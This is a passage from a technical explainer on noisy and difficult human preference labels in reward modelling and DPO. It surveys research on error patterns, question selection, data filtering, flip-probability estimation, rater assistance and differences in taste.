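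In most of these patterns, errors fall on pairs that are close in value or look alike, and such errors can be fairly harmless. In one test, a small AI model that processes images compared pictures of a pole balancing on a cart. It was wrong 46% of the time, mostly on nearly identical pictures, yet the program that learned from its answers did far better than one trained with the same share of uniform errors. Errors over a hidden bug are different because the programs look alike but differ greatly in value. Magnitude noise, which depends on neither likeness nor predicted reward, was often easier for RIME to handle than uniform noise.

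None of the study's labels came from people, so it can't show which pattern real raters follow. If most raters miss a certain kind of bug, a reward model will learn to predict their mistake, and a filter will then flag the label from the rater who found the bug as suspicious.

### Choosing easier questions

Designers can instead avoid questions that people are likely to get wrong. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studied robots that show a person two possible movements and ask which is better. A popular method at the time chose questions to eliminate as many candidate rewards as possible. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a choice between two identical movements scores as high on this method's measure as any other question. The method could lead a robot to ask whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

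They chose the question with the highest information gain instead:

information gain = robot's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering

Suppose the robot gives both answers equal probability, so its uncertainty is 1 bit. If the person would be equally torn under every candidate reward, their uncertainty is also 1 bit and the robot learns nothing. If half of the candidate rewards would make the person 95% likely to pick the first movement, and the other half 95% likely to pick the second, the person's uncertainty is only 0.29 bits, so the robot gains 0.71 bits of information.

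In tests with 15 people in two simulations and 12 people with a real robot, participants found these questions easier. Those in the simulations also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from these questions.

But the method calculates ease from the predicted rewards, using a softmax with a precision of 1. A question counts as easy if the options differ a lot in value, so the choice between cash piles and the choice between sealed envelopes would score the same. The participants' own ratings of ease served only as a check afterwards. Designers can subtract a penalty for each question, and one version of the penalty favours pairs that differ mainly in a single feature. This version is closer to a separate measure of difficulty, because such pairs involve little of the trade-off that lowers Shubatt and Yang's ratio.

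Avoiding hard questions also leaves gaps in what the robot learns. A person may struggle to say how much speed they would give up for a lower risk of breaking a plate, but the robot still has to decide how fast to move. If it only asks people to choose between two movements when one is both faster and safer, it never learns how to make that trade-off.

### Dropping hard pairs or keeping only those

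Chatbot developers often start with a large set of existing comparisons, so they select pairs after raters have judged them. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained models on one half of a dataset, measured their loss on the other half, and treated pairs with a high loss as difficult. Training new chatbots with DPO on only the easier pairs improved their win rates on an automated benchmark by 9 to 16%.

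A high loss means that the models predicted the opposite choice or were nearly undecided. The loss measures how hard a label is for a model to predict, which can differ from how hard the comparison is for a person. In UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, the labels come from AI feedback rather than from people.

Gao and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs are not mainly mislabelled, because reversing the labels on the hardest 40% didn't help. This rules out the possibility that most of the labels were wrong, but raters could still have been guessing, since half the labels would then be wrong both before and after the reversal. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs, which is better evidence that these pairs contain useful information. The best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion.

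*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends the opposite, keeping the pairs with the smallest gaps in predicted reward. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) reports that ordinary DPO does worse when trained on small-gap pairs, but argues for training on them differently instead of discarding them. It cites evidence that removing them can make a chatbot less truthful.

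A reward model may predict only a small gap between two responses for several reasons, which may help explain the disagreement. The responses may be about equally good, in which case dropping the pair loses little information. The model may not have learned enough about the subject, and training on the pair could improve it. Or raters may have missed a serious flaw, in which case the pair needs a better label. A developer can't tell which reason applies from the predicted gap alone. Dropping all such pairs removes evidence about subtle flaws along with the noise, but keeping them all without correcting the labels preserves the raters' mistakes.

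### Estimating the chance of a mistake

The method that Xu and colleagues propose keeps all the pairs but estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. It assumes that a rater first forms a preference according to softmax, and that something then reverses the label with probability ε:

P(label) = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Here p is the softmax probability of the choice. If the true gap is 3 and ε is 0.4, raters pick the better response 59% of the time. An ordinary reward model fitted to this rate would give a gap of about 0.4, while a model that included the correct ε would recover the 3. With this ε, the rate can't exceed 60%, however large the gap is. This fits the case of a hidden bug, since a rater who hasn't found the bug won't choose more accurately because its consequences are worse. If the errors came from low softmax precision instead, a large enough gap would nearly eliminate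 them.

The program predicts ε from the lengths of the two responses, how surprising their wording is to a language model, and their predicted rewards. Length and wording measure difficulty without relying on predicted reward, so this method goes further than the selection methods. It also needs only one label per pair, unlike the image-labelling models that infer difficulty from disagreement. The predicted ε changes how much each pair affects training. A pair with an ε of 0.5 has no effect, and a higher ε makes the program favour the response the rater rejected.

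This is risky for the same reason as allowing negative precision. If people really dislike long answers, a program that links length to mistakes could override their choices. Xu and colleagues prove that the method recovers the right preferences if its estimates of ε are accurate, and that it can learn ε quickly if it already has the right preferences. Their proofs don't cover a program that starts without accurate estimates or the right preferences.

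The largest gains came on data with artificial errors, which the researchers created by reversing labels according to features like those the method uses. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels reversed, a small model trained with the method predicted the correct label 71% of the time, compared with 54% for the best competing method. Without added errors, the lead was smaller, at 73% to 71%, and the chatbot's responses were no better than with ordinary DPO.

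### Helping raters with the hard pairs

Helping raters with hard questions keeps those questions in the data. It requires an estimate of difficulty only to decide where help is most worthwhile. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project to collect comparisons, checked several ways of labelling against a trusted set of human labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
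|---|---|---|
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| AI guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| AI guided by people, with similar examples | 93% | 84% |

Combining people and AI clearly helped on objective pairs, although the table doesn't separate pairs that are hard to judge from easy ones. The report also warns that annotators may not be experts in every kind of maths or coding problem.

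Help for raters has to add information. Zhu and colleagues found that rewriting an explanation in a different style didn't help judges catch errors. Comparing the answer with the model's other attempts at the same maths problem and pointing out contradictions did help, as did outside fact-checking for factual questions. In the bug example, the equivalent would be a test with very large inputs, which the rater might not think to write.

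*RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating what would happen if a person followed a chatbot's advice, and asking for feedback only afterward. For example, a rater who sees a program crash doesn't have to find the bug by reading the code. The simulation has to be accurate, because raters won't see a flaw that it leaves out. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests whether people find it easier to judge critiques of an answer, and critiques of those critiques, than the answer itself.

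Help can also push raters towards a conclusion, as the hint about economists did in Enke and Shubatt's experiment. An AI assistant that misses the same errors as the chatbot could make raters more confident without making them more accurate.

### Disagreement about taste

Raters can disagree even if nobody makes a mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates wrong labels from preferences that depend on the user, and gives the example of a detailed answer that one person likes and another finds too wordy. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the detailed answer, and 60% also prefer a correct program to one with a hidden bug. A reward model fits the same reward gap, 0.4, to both pairs. This gap understates the difference between the programs, which nearly every rater would care about, and averages two groups of raters who may each have a strong preference about the answers.

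Figures for label noise often mix careless errors with differences in taste. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) cites noise rates above 20% in many datasets, but also points out that individual comparisons have no known right answer. Without one, a rater with unusual tastes can look careless.

Removing unreliable raters therefore requires care. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some ratings reflect no real opinion, because people answer even when they have none. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency is a better reason to remove raters than disagreement with the majority, since a person with unusual but settled tastes should give the same answer twice. Checking for inconsistency still misses raters who overlook the same bug every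 time, and removing people could leave out a group whose views differ from everyone else's.

Developers can separate the two kinds of disagreement more directly by giving raters the missing information and asking again. Once raters have seen the program fail, the 60% should rise towards 95%. Telling raters that one answer is longer should change little, because they could already see that. If the split persists, the chatbot should ask each user how much detail they want.
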